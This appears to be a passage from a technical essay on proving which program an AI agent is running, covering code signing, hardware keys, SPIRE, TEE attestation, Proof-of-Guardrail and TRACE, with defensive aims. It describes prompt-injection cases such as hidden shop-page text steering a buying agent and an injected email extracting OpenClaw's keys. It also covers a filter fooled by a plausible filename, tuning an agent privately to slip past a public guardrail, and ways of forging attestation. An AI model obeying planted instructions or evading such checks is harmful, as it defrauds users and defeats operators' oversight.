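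The evidence is thinnest for cases in which operators secretly take over agents they advertise as autonomous. Grigor and colleagues cite only three posts on X from 2024 for the impersonation cases mentioned earlier and for others in which developers allegedly manipulated outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments. In one post, the writer claims to have evidence from the logging system of a project called raiba ai that a developer wrote messages attributed to the AI. Such accusations may be correct, but Grigor and colleagues cite no independent investigation.

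In at least one lawsuit, an investor alleges that the founders of a cryptocurrency project promoted fake AI and manipulated token markets. ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death* reports that Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian, brought the proposed class action against the founders of Zerebro.

If the accusations are true, a person replaced the program while the project's own credential stayed valid. An outsider probably couldn't prove this without a leak or a confession, because the operator controls both the agent and its logs. The shortage of confirmed cases may therefore reflect how hard this swap is to detect more than how often it happens.

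### How prompt injection differs

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the language model follows them while the approved code keeps running. Suppose a shop tells AI assistants, in hidden text on its product page, that its laptop is the only one in stock. The buyer's agent acts on this and pays $1,480 there instead of $1,380 elsewhere. P placed the order, so even perfect evidence of what code was running would not have exposed the attack.

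P's rules still apply, so the hidden sentence can influence which laptop the model chooses but cannot make P pay more than $1,500. P′ does not have that limit, and the attacker does not need to mislead the model.

Better protection for the key does not prevent injection either. Sambrook and Sovio studied agents that sign documents with a key held in hardware. The hardware cannot distinguish a request the operator intended from one an attacker planted in a document. This is a confused-deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of the wrong person. Without the further checks that Sambrook and Sovio propose, attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials with three models that sometimes obeyed planted instructions.

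An injection can also lead to a substitution. Sambrook and Sovio cite reports that an injected email made OpenClaw give up private keys in under five minutes, after which an attacker could run any program under the victim's identity. On Moltbook, 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts as malicious. Some encouraged agents to install untrusted skills or run commands on their own machines. An agent that obeys such a post may then run different code, even though it was running its approved code when it read the post.

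The theft from AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, is hard to classify for this reason. On 18 March 2025, an intruder gained access to the dashboard that controls the agent, and the agent's wallet sent the intruder about 55 ETH (roughly $100,000). The agent's maintainer says in The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* that the loss did not result from manipulating the agent. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes the maintainer as saying the intruder queued two malicious replies. The agent's own account said it had been "baited" into sending the money. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes the queued items as prompts.

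If they were finished replies, the intruder was writing in the agent's place, as a dishonest host could. If they were prompts, the agent's usual program read and acted on them, which is closer to an injection, though through the operator's own controls. The transfer from the wallet would look the same either way.

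## Do code signing, hardware key storage and workload identity solve the problem?

An engineer protecting the laptop order would probably start with existing tools. Code signing shows who published a program, a hardware device keeps thieves from copying the private key, and a workload identity system inspects a program before giving it a key. All three stop real attacks, but their designers were mostly protecting operators from outsiders, and the shop may need protection from the operator.

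### Code signing and build records

To sign a program, the publisher hashes the finished file, signs the hash and publishes the signature with the file. A customer downloads both, hashes the file again and runs Verify. If the check succeeds, the file is the one signed with the publisher's key. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, describe this as binding a producer's identity to a particular file. They note that a bare hash on a download page shows only that the content matches, not where it came from.

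Signing is most useful when a file passes through many hands. A company might download P from a public registry, keep a copy on an internal server, and carry that copy to machines with no internet connection. The signature can still be checked on each copy, even though the registry's access controls no longer protect it. Registries can also fail. Kalu and Davis mention a 2013 break-in at RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, and a 2016 bug there that could have let someone replace certain files. A customer who checked the publisher's signature would notice a replaced file.

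A dishonest publisher can sign a malicious program. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, could have signed the malicious version as validly as the clean ones. Signatures could still have protected users who insisted on Postmark's own, because the package was not Postmark's and they would have rejected every version.

The publisher's signature also does not show which source code produced the file. Several projects address this:

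- *SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for build records. At the higher levels, a build service compiles the program and signs a record of the source it used, the build process and the hash of the result.
- *Sigstore* issues short-lived signing certificates to people and build systems that log in with an existing account. It enters signatures in a public log, where publishers can look for any they did not make.
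- *Reproducible builds* give exactly the same file whenever someone compiles the same source with the same tools. A customer can compare hashes instead of relying on the build service.

With all of these in place, the shop could read the source of P, rebuild it and confirm that the hash matches the signed file. The firm could then run P′ on its server, and every check would still succeed, because the shop is checking the file, not what the server is running. An old version of P with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, because it was signed at release.

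An operating system can refuse to start any program that lacks an approved signature. This protects the firm from an intruder who replaces P but doesn't have the access to turn the check off. The firm's own administrators have that access, and the shop cannot tell from an order whether the check was on.

### Thompson's compiler

Matching the source code to the file is also less conclusive than it looks. Thompson explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using the example of a compiler, the program that turns source code into a file the machine can run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the next.

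Thompson began with a harmless case. Suppose programmers want a compiler to accept "\v" for the vertical tab character, whose number is 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize "\v", so they first put the number 11 in the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler recognizes "\v", so they can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v". From then on, the number is in the compiled compiler but not in its source.

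An attacker can hide malicious code in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler that inserts a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program.
2. Add more code that inserts both additions whenever it compiles the compiler itself.
3. Compile this version and install it as the official compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

Anyone who now compiles the clean compiler source gets the malicious compiler again, and that compiler adds the secret password to a clean login program. Thompson noted that the attack leaves "no trace in source anywhere".

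A compiler with a similar addition could leave the $1,500 limit out of P even though the limit is in the source code. A reproducible build would not reveal this if everyone used the same compiler, because they would all get the same bad file. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, gives two examples of real attacks of this kind, the infections of the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015.

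The post also links to a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden code and its output is reproducible, the final file matches the one it produces when compiling its own source. Hidden code would cause a difference, unless the second compiler contains the same code.

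Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, which would rule out trusting nearly all software. A narrower lesson for the shop is that a match between a file and its published source is only as reliable as the tools that built the file. A firm that wants to cheat the shop doesn't need a malicious compiler, though, because starting a different program is much easier.

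### Keys that cannot be copied

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores keys and signs with them. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that does similar work inside an ordinary computer, and a smart card is a portable version. Each device can generate a private key and keep it inside. A program sends the device a message and a reference to the key, and receives the signature. Many support a standard interface, PKCS#11.

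If the design firm had kept its key in such a device, the thief who copied the server's files would not have obtained it. Such a device would also have prevented the theft of the OpenClaw key, although the malware would still have taken the agent's memory and access token.

This protection depends on how the operator sets up the device. According to HSM maker Thales' manual *Application security*, operators usually back up a key soon after generating it and only then prevent it from leaving the device, which leaves another copy to protect. Stanley-Oakes' *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes* notes that giving keys conflicting roles has allowed attackers to recover secret keys. For instance, if one key may both encrypt other keys for export and decrypt ordinary data, an attacker can export a secret key in encrypted form and have the device decrypt it.

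The wrong program may still be able to use a key that nobody can copy. *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, a version of the PKCS#11 specification, warns that a rogue application can obtain the PIN of the device holding the key or change the commands sent to the device. If P′ runs under P's account with the same PIN, the device will sign for P′.

Hardware storage still helps a good deal against the thief, who can use the key only until the firm shuts them out of the server. (The thief could sign orders in advance, but these would fail if the shop demands a signature over a fresh number.) Hardware storage does not restrain the operator, who is supposed to have access. A TPM can also record what software a machine loads as it starts, as Otsuka and colleagues mention, but storing a key in one does not by itself give the shop that record.

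### Checking each request for a signature

Sambrook and Sovio built a system to stop an agent from misusing a hardware key after it reads planted instructions. It has five layers:

1. Only agents that the operator has registered can reach the key store.
2. Each conversation gets a short session, which fixes the user's original request and the maximum number of signatures.
3. Fixed rules check which tools the agent may use, how often it has signed, whether it has read outside material, and whether the document has the expected hash.
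4. A second language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.
5. The hardware signs.

Checking the document against an expected hash gives the strongest protection. Before the agent reads anything, the operator hashes the document the agent should sign and registers the hash through a channel the agent cannot access. If the agent submits a different document, the system refuses to sign it. If the operator cannot know the document in advance, a person has to approve the signature.

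The main experiment combined three tasks with four attacks and ran each combination four times on each of three models, for 144 trials. Two attacks were meant to get the wrong document signed, one to get an extra document signed before the main task, and one to make the agent reveal the private key. Without the defences, attacks succeeded in 26 trials, the 18.1% mentioned earlier. With all five layers, none succeeded, although with this many trials the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to 2.6%.

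The comparison also shows that hardware does little against misuse. For the three signing attacks, Sambrook and Sovio kept the key store in place and turned off only the checks around it, and 18 of 108 attempts succeeded. For the fourth attack, they compared the key store with an ordinary key file. The models revealed the file's contents in 8 of 36 trials, whereas with the key store there was no file to read.

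The perfect score is not very surprising, because the operator had registered the correct hash and any different document would fail the comparison. The attack trials used a software imitation of an HSM. The system's functional tests also passed on a real TPM, but the chip was slow. A signature took about a third of a second, and when 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 signing calls failed.

Another experiment tested the language-model filter alone. The user asked for a signature on contract.txt, and a poisoned tool description directed the agent to another document. None of 60 attacks succeeded when that document was called appendix_b.txt, but the filter blocked nothing in 60 trials when it was called contract_v2_final_approved.txt. Under that name, attacks succeeded 44 times with the filter and 45 times without it. The filter receives the file's name and size and part of its hash, but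 not its contents, so a plausible name was enough to get past it. Sambrook and Sovio therefore rely on the registered hash or a person's approval, and use the filter to reduce the number of approvals.

This design suits a shopping agent poorly, since the firm cannot hash an order before the agent has found a laptop. But the firm could move the $1,500 limit out of P and into the software that guards the key. P′ could then still run on the server, but it could not get a signature on a $2,400 order. This would improve protection against an intruder who can replace P but cannot alter the guard software. The shop would gain less, because the firm can remove the limit from that software too. Sambrook and Sovio do not consider threats from a compromised kernel, the core of the operating system.

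Some platforms can restrict a key to one program. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a demonstration tool that obtains cloud credentials for engineers using Macs. The tool's private key is in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected hardware component, and only the signed tool can use it. App Attest, which arrived with macOS 27 in 2026, also lets a remote server check that a request came from an untampered copy of the tool. This comes close to confining a key to P, provided the server trusts Apple's hardware and software.

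But Apple's system verifies the credential tool, not the AI agent that calls it. The tool detects an agent by checking for environment variables that products such as Claude Code set for the programs they start. A malicious agent could remove these variables, and Steele calls the detection best-effort, meant more for keeping useful records than for enforcing restrictions.

### Inspecting a program before it gets a key

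A workload is a running piece of software, such as a web service or an agent's control program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving workloads identities, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. Kurtz and Krawiecka call SPIFFE the recommended identity standard for AI agents in enterprises. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among SPIFFE's users.

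SPIRE has a central server and a component on every machine that inspects programs. Its documentation calls this component an agent, but "inspector" avoids confusion with AI agents. In outline, SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* gives these steps:

1. An administrator registers an identity and the properties a program must have to receive it, such as a user account or file path.
2. The inspector starts and proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider.
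3. The server sends it the list of identities that programs on this machine may receive.
4. The inspector obtains certificates for those identities from the server and stores them.
5. A program starts and requests its identity.
6. The inspector finds out from the operating system which process made the request and looks up its properties.
7. If they match a registered entry, the inspector hands over the identity.

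The program needs no password for step 5, so the operator doesn't have to store a long-lived secret alongside it. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that the interface is unauthenticated by design, which is why it serves only programs on the same machine. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, adds that the inspector generates the private keys on the machine, that they never cross the network, and that they last one hour by default. With that default, a stolen key can be used for at most an hour.

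The required properties can include the program's code. *Agent plugin*, a page of SPIRE's documentation, describes an option, off by default, that computes the SHA-256 hash of the program's executable file. An administrator can also require a particular container image (a package holding a program and the files it needs) or one signed by the company's build system. If the firm registers the hash of P, an honest inspector on an honest machine will give the key to P but not to P′. Code signing could not do this because it does not involve checking running programs.

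#### What if the host controls the inspector?

The inspector learns about programs from the machine's operating system, so whoever controls the operating system can give it false information. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this using an account with full administrative (root) access. They made the inspector identify their own process as another program and obtained that program's identity. They have not seen the technique used in a real attack, but advise operators to assume that root access to a machine gives access to every identity assigned to it. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) explains that the inspector loads identities in advance for every program the machine may host, which makes the problem worse.

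The firm runs the central server, so it can replace the hash of P in the register with the hash of P′ without deceiving the inspector. The shop would receive a valid certificate from the firm's server either way. Lampson and colleagues acknowledged the same difficulty in their 1992 design.

#### What if the program changes after the check?

The inspector examines P when P requests its identity. P might place an order 40 minutes later, after an attacker has exploited a bug to run other instructions inside the same process. Those instructions can use the key, or copy it to another machine, where it works until it expires. Repeating the hash check might not help, because it covers the executable file, not the process's memory. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) credits Kil and colleagues with arguing that such checks must cover a program's state both at startup and as it changes while running.

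#### What if the file is only an interpreter?

Many agents are Python programs. The operating system runs the Python interpreter, which reads the agent's code from a separate text file. If SPIRE hashes the executable, it hashes the interpreter. It would get the same hash for P, P′ and an unrelated Python script on that machine, even if the inspector is honest and the register is correct.

The firm can fix this by packaging P and its interpreter in one container image and requiring the image's hash. The hash would then cover the agent's code, but not a system prompt or add-on that P downloads after it starts.

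### Who takes the measurement?

A verifier can judge any of these defences by asking who takes the measurement, when they take it, and whether the suspected party can alter it.

| Defence | Who examines what | When | Can the operator get around it? | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing and build records | Anyone with the file can check its origin | Before the program starts | Yes, by starting another file | Someone who alters the file during distribution |
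| Hardware key storage | Nobody examines the program | Never | Yes, by connecting another program | A thief who copies files |
| Sambrook and Sovio's checks | Software around the key examines each request | Before each signature | Yes, by changing the checks | An attacker who plants instructions |
| SPIRE | An inspector on the same machine examines the process | When the program requests its identity | Yes, by changing the register or the machine | Other programs on an honest machine, and key thieves after expiry |

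*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, certain tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values just before the model runs. The check is well timed, but it runs inside the same process. The paper states that signing the result would add nothing, because no separate party produces the measurement.

For the firm, which trusts its own administrators, an inspector on its own server may be enough. The shop needs a measurement that the firm cannot forge, taken of the running program and tied to the key that signs the order. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes adding this to SPIFFE by making the credential for each action depend on a measurement from a trusted execution environment, so that evidence of what is running would come from the processor rather than the operator's software.

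## How can hardware attestation tie a key to a running program?

A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a computer, can give the shop a measurement that the design firm cannot forge, because the hardware takes the measurement and signs it with a key the firm does not control. The shop must trust the hardware's maker, and sometimes a cloud company, but it no longer has to rely on the firm's claim about what is running.

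### What the hardware measures

The processor encrypts a TEE's memory and blocks outside access to it, even by the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among a cloud company's customers). AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine this way. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves instead set aside part of a rented server and rely on Amazon's hypervisor to isolate it.

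As software loads into the TEE, the hardware hashes it and stores the hash where the software cannot change it. This hash, called the measurement, is different for P and P′. The shop compares it with a reference value, the measurement it expects from the approved program. Anyone who can reproduce the build can compute the reference value. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft standard, defines a common format for publishing such values.

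A launch measurement covers only what is present at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a resulting problem in the company's cloud software. Two programs on the same protected machine had identical attestation reports because both started after the machine was measured. Either could have fetched the other's secrets, so the company added a separate identity for each program.

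Software inside the TEE can extend the measurement by checking whatever it loads later. The hosting company Tinfoil does this for model weights, which usually load after startup. It puts a hash of the weights into the measured configuration, and the operating system checks every disk read against that hash. The same method could cover a system prompt, though many agents load unmeasured prompts and tools.

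### From a random number to a trusted key

Suppose the firm runs P in a TEE on its rented server, and the shop wants to know which program will sign the orders.

1. As P loads, the hardware records its measurement m.
2. P generates a new key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The shop sends a fresh random number n.
4. P gives the hardware n and a hash of its new public key K.
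5. The hardware signs an attestation report with its attestation key:

report = Sign(attestation key, (m, n, H(K)))

6. P sends the shop the report, K, and the certificates for the attestation key.

Some TEEs offer only one 64-byte field for the program's own data, so P fills it with a single hash of n and K.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the verifier. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, m must match the reference value, and n must be fresh. To rely on the key, the shop must also hash K and find the same hash in the report.

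That last check depends on what P's code does. Any program in a TEE can request a report containing the hash of any key, including a key that its operator keeps in a file, but the report will also contain that program's measurement. If the measurement is P's, the shop knows that P supplied the hash. From the code, the shop also knows that P supplies only the hash of a key it has just generated, never exports the private half, and signs only its own orders. Therefore only P can sign with the key, and a valid signature under K means that P produced the order. If P had a function for exporting its keys, the report would be just as valid, but the signature would no longer show that P produced the order.

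The shop needs the report only at the start of a session. After that, it checks ordinary signatures under K.

The verifier must also decide how long to rely on one report, because an attacker who exploits a bug in P after launch doesn't change the launch measurement. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public draft led by the US research organisation MITRE, propose that software inside the TEE keep checking the operating system and running processes, by default every 60 seconds. If no evidence arrives for two intervals, the verifier stops trusting the machine. They acknowledge that an attacker whose behaviour stays within the expected pattern would escape these checks. They also require the verifier to reject outdated firmware, and hardware with debugging switched on.

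Many systems tie the report to the key of the encrypted connection instead of a key for signing messages. Without either tie, a dishonest server could pass on a genuine report from another machine. But large websites often end the customer's encrypted connection at a load balancer or security filter in front of their servers, so the customer sees that device's key, not the TEE's. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real-world deployments. A signed order avoids the problem because the signature under K travels with the order through any number of intermediate machines.

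The certificates also determine whom the shop has to trust. With AMD's or Intel's processors, the shop can follow the certificates from the report to the manufacturer's root key. Some cloud companies check the hardware's report themselves and issue a signed result, so the shop has to trust them too. A chip maker can also run an online checking service, and the shop then depends on that service as well as the chips. Spina and colleagues want every piece of evidence labelled with the route it took. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, concedes that such evidence "narrows the set of parties you have to trust" but never removes the need to trust someone. It mentions a physical attack on TEEs that uses a device costing under $1,000 connected to the computer's memory.

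### Releasing an existing key to approved code

A program that generates a new key each time it starts cannot use the public key already on the firm's website. The alternative is to store the existing private key with a key service, which releases it only to a program with an approved measurement. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes this for a company that wants to run its secret model on somebody else's machines. In outline:

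1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key service the decryption key and a release policy.
2. The machine's operator starts the approved software in a TEE.
3. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the software returns evidence about the processor, any GPU and itself, all tied to that number.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values.
5. The key service checks this result and the requester's identity, and sends the key over a secure channel.
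6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory.

For the laptop order, the stored secret would be the firm's signing key. P′ would have the wrong measurement, so it would not receive the key. The shop could keep using the public key it has on file and would not have to read attestation reports.

But the shop would then be relying on the key service. A firm that runs its own service can add P′ to the approved list, and a firm that generated the key on an ordinary computer may have a copy. The signatures would look the same in either case. This method can protect the shop only if someone other than the firm runs the service, or the service runs in a TEE under a policy the shop can inspect. The key must also have been inside protected hardware from the start. Key release as NVIDIA describes it avoids this difficulty because the policy protects the party that sets it.

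The Weight Custody Manifest is a proposed open format for such policies. A manifest identifies a set of model weights and lists the measurements of the software that may unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the format requires the key service to send a single-use challenge and to encrypt the model key so that only the program that supplied the evidence can read it. The program must also renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the program must stop serving and erase the key.

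The article's author, Imran Siddique, works for OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. He ran a small example that released a key for the approved measurement but not for a changed one. The example used made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested the policy check but no hardware. The reference software also passed 91 of its own test cases, which Siddique describes as a self-test, not independent certification. He adds that approving a program does not remove any function it has for exporting the weights.

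### Which step stops which attacker?

The four attackers from the laptop example now face a verifier that demands an attestation report for the key.

| Attacker | Attempt | What stops it | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Runs P′ on another machine | A copied report names a key the thief cannot use, and a new report shows the measurement of P′ | Run P itself and claim to be the firm |
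| Operator | Installs the sales agent that raises prices, or types quotes by hand | The measurement doesn't match, and the operator cannot read the private key | Have the dishonest version approved, if it controls the reference value |
| Host | Alters P to favour one shop | A change before launch alters the measurement, and the TEE blocks changes in memory | Cut off connections to other shops, or pass on only one of several results |
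| Publisher | Ships an update that copies orders to an outside address | The update has a new measurement | Get the update approved before anyone notices the extra line |

Anyone can run a public program in a rented TEE and obtain a good report for a new key, so the firm must also sign K with its published long-term key to show that this copy of P is its own. A thief who has stolen the long-term key can run another copy of P and sign that copy's key instead. The thief's orders would then pass both checks, but P would still limit each one to $1,500. The firm can reduce this risk further by keeping the long-term key offline and using it only when P restarts.

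Attestation guards against the operator only if someone else sets the reference value. The design firm, as the shop's customer, can use the value from the trade association that reviewed the sales agent. If the firm instead accepts whatever value the shop publishes, the owner can change the program and publish a new value to match. Spina and colleagues address a related problem by having the platform's supplier set the values for the operating system and monitoring tools, and a customer's administrator cannot override those values. The customer still sets the values for its own application, so this does not help a stranger who distrusts the customer.

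### Proof-of-Guardrail

Attestation seems to require a program that the verifier can inspect, but many firms would rather not publish their prompts and purchasing strategy. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that divides the agent in two. The developer's own agent stays private, while a public wrapper contains a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages and actions against safety rules.

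The TEE measures the wrapper as it starts. The wrapper then loads the private agent and passes the user's question x to it. All the agent's model calls go through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail before it releases a response r. It then requests an attestation report containing

d = H(x, r)

The user checks the hardware's signature, compares the measurement with the published wrapper, and recomputes d from the question and response. If all three checks pass, the response came through that guardrail, although the user learns nothing about the agent's prompts.

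Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using GPT-5.1 as the model. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they changed a byte of the report, the signature check failed in all 100 trials, and when they changed the response, the hash check failed in all 100 trials. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch these changes, so the trials mainly show that the software performs its checks correctly. The trials did not include attacks on the TEE itself.

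The system made the agents slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | With Proof-of-Guardrail | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response to a ToxicChat prompt | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing a report took about another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The percentages are rough because response times varied widely (the average was 2.83 seconds, with a spread of 1.66 seconds either way) and every task relied on outside model services. A delay of less than a second is unlikely to matter for a laptop order.

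The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that can run OpenClaw without a TEE. That is roughly $140 a month instead of $8. Nitro needs the larger server because the wrapper, its operating system and all its supporting software have to fit in the protected memory. An operator who already rents a large server would see a much smaller increase.

Jin and colleagues warn that an agent can be unsafe even when there is proof that its guardrail ran. In their test, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it in private until the agent's harmful responses get through. Their example is a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. A simple rule like the $1,500 limit is harder to get around, because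 comparing two numbers gives the same result however the agent words its order.

If the private agent can run commands in the TEE, it may also be able to attack the wrapper and bypass the guardrail without changing the launch measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text, such as prompts, and no executable code. The reports in their Telegram demonstration cover the response but not the question, so someone could present a genuine "No, that is too risky" as the answer to a question nobody asked the agent. Users must also trust Amazon to measure the wrapper honestly, and decide for themselves whether to trust the outside model.

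### TRACE: what the record contains and what its backers promise

Proof-of-Guardrail has its own evidence format, but a shop dealing with hundreds of agents would want a common one. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is the most prominent attempt at a common format. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it. The foundation took over TRACE's governance from OPAQUE in August 2026, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work.

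AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), the project's summary of version 0.1, gives an example of a record. It is a signed file that includes:

- the type of hardware and the measurement
- a hash of the policy, meaning the rules for the agent's actions, and whether the software was enforcing them
- a hash of the log of tool calls, and the number of calls
- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights
- a verifier's judgement of the evidence
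- the public key for checking the record

The foundation says in its announcement that TRACE will provide "cryptographically verifiable" records of how agents handled data. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes further and claims that, once TRACE is widely adopted, people can limit what agents do and "prove what they actually did" (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*).

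The policy's hash in the record identifies the rules but doesn't show that they are good. The log's hash reveals later changes to the log, but the outside service that received a payment request may have done something that isn't in the log. If the agent uses a remote model, the agent's operator cannot hash the weights and has to copy the hash from the provider. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this number is weak evidence of how many organisations rely on the records.

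AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes the reference implementation, a gateway between an agent and its tools. Before the gateway handles any calls, its code, rules and configuration go into the attestation report. A signing key that never leaves the TEE then signs a record for each session or, if the operator prefers, each call. The agent can run elsewhere, and the report does not measure it. For the laptop order, the firm could put the $1,500 limit in the gateway's rules. P′ could run outside the TEE, but it could not pay $2,400 unless it had another way to reach the payment service.

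A shop would have to read such a record carefully. The gateway's "advisory" setting logs forbidden calls but lets them through. On a computer with no special hardware, the gateway can run in a development mode whose records carry a signature but no hardware evidence. By default, it checks for a TPM before a standard AMD or Intel TEE and uses the first it finds, although the project rates a TPM's assurance as medium and a TEE's as high. Its evidence stays valid for 24 hours by default, whereas Spina and colleagues recommend 60-second checks. AgenTrust calls both the format and the gateway developer previews, which may still change in incompatible ways.

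TRACE and other proposals build on existing internet standards. IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), a February draft, defines standard statements about a model's weights, the origin of its training data and its rules for data access. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a March draft, defines a receipt for each request to a model in a TEE. The receipt contains the model's identity and hashes of the input and output, but is explicitly not meant to prove that the model is correct. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* pairs TRACE with the highest level of the company's agent toolkit for organisations that need hardware evidence for regulators.

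### Public logs of approved programs

A reference value is only useful if the verifier knows that it belongs to a trustworthy program. Few customers will read the code, and a dishonest publisher could give one customer a special version with its own reference value. This is harder to hide if the publisher records the measurement of every release in a public log, where entries can be added but not removed. The log's operator regularly signs a hash that depends on every entry so far, so anyone who kept an earlier hash can detect changes to the entries it covers.

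Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, works this way. Apple logs the measurement of every production version of the server software, and a user's device sends its request only to servers whose measurements are in the log. Apple also publishes the software images so researchers can inspect them.

With a log like this, the publisher in the laptop example would have to list the update that copies orders before any verifier would accept it. The log does not stop the publisher from listing it, so someone still has to examine the new version and report the problem. Customers who updated automatically may lose data in the meantime.

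Spina and colleagues propose recording each attestation result in a public log, so that a service that hides a failure from its customers would contradict its own log. They say a discrepancy would prove the deception "publicly and irrefutably". But if the log and the customers both receive the same false result, there is no discrepancy to find. TRACE also has a public registry for its records.

### Power, privacy and control over one's own machine

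If shops start requiring attestation, agents will need hardware from makers the shops accept. Version 0.1 of TRACE supports Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware and OPAQUE's own platform. These manufacturers decide which chips receive certificates and can withdraw them. A cloud company that checks reports for others can refuse to vouch for a customer. An operator whose old office computer lacks accepted hardware would be shut out even if its agent were honest.

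Supporters can reply that each verifier chooses which of several manufacturers to trust, and that anyone can rent suitable hardware for about $140 a month, the price Jin and colleagues paid. Vendor-neutral governance should also stop one company from writing the format to suit itself. But it doesn't change who issues the certificates, and AMD, Intel and Microsoft, which helped develop TRACE, also sell the hardware and cloud services it relies on. This dependence matters a great deal if ordinary transactions need attestation, but little if only unusual ones do.

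Attestation can also reveal more than the operator intends. AMD's usual attestation key is unique to one chip, so two shops that compare reports could discover that two apparently unrelated agents share a machine. An attacker can use the measurement to identify the exact software version and try its known bugs. A hash can also leak a secret. If the shop knows everything in P's configuration except the spending limit, it can hash the configuration with every plausible limit until one matches, and learn that the firm would pay up to $1,500. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to the configuration before hashing it.

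Spina and colleagues keep the raw evidence inside the protected environment and publish only a signed pass, alert or fail. A cloud company's signed statement can also leave out the chip's identity. Both approaches improve privacy by having someone else examine the evidence, so the shop has to trust that examiner. Some attestation schemes avoid this trade-off by using signatures that show a genuine chip made the report without revealing which one. These signatures make it harder to exclude a chip whose key has leaked.

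The complaint about ownership is clearest in Weight Custody Manifests. The customer owns the machine and has the encrypted model on its disk, but the model's builder helps decide which software may open the model. If the permission lapses, the model stops running. The customer agreed to this, and without such protection the builder might not have supplied the weights.

The design firm has not given up anything comparable, because it can still run P′ and only loses the ability to present it as P. This reply works while other shops accept unattested agents, but it is weak if every shop and bank requires an approved measurement. The firm could then be unable to trade after fixing a bug in its agent, because correcting a typo changes the measurement as completely as deleting a spending limit does. The divided design of Jin and colleagues reduces this problem. If the shop checks only the measurement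 of a small wrapper that enforces the limit, the firm can change its prompts and purchasing strategy without anyone's approval.

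## How can attestation vouch for a program that is not running?

An attestation report is itself a signature, so it has the same limit as the signature on an order. A valid report proves that something able to use the attestation key signed the measurement of P, but not that P is running now on the machine that sends the orders.

The attestation report may be genuine but come from a different machine. It may describe a program that has changed since the hardware measured it. If someone has extracted the attestation key, the report may describe a program that never ran.

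### Reports borrowed from another machine

Suppose the shop requires the report to include a fresh random number but not a key. The operator wants to run P′ and pass it off as P. Because P is public, the operator can rent a second machine with a genuine TEE and run P there.

1. The shop sends a random number n to P′.
2. P′ forwards n to the second machine.
3. The hardware there signs (m, n), where m is the measurement of P, and P returns the report.
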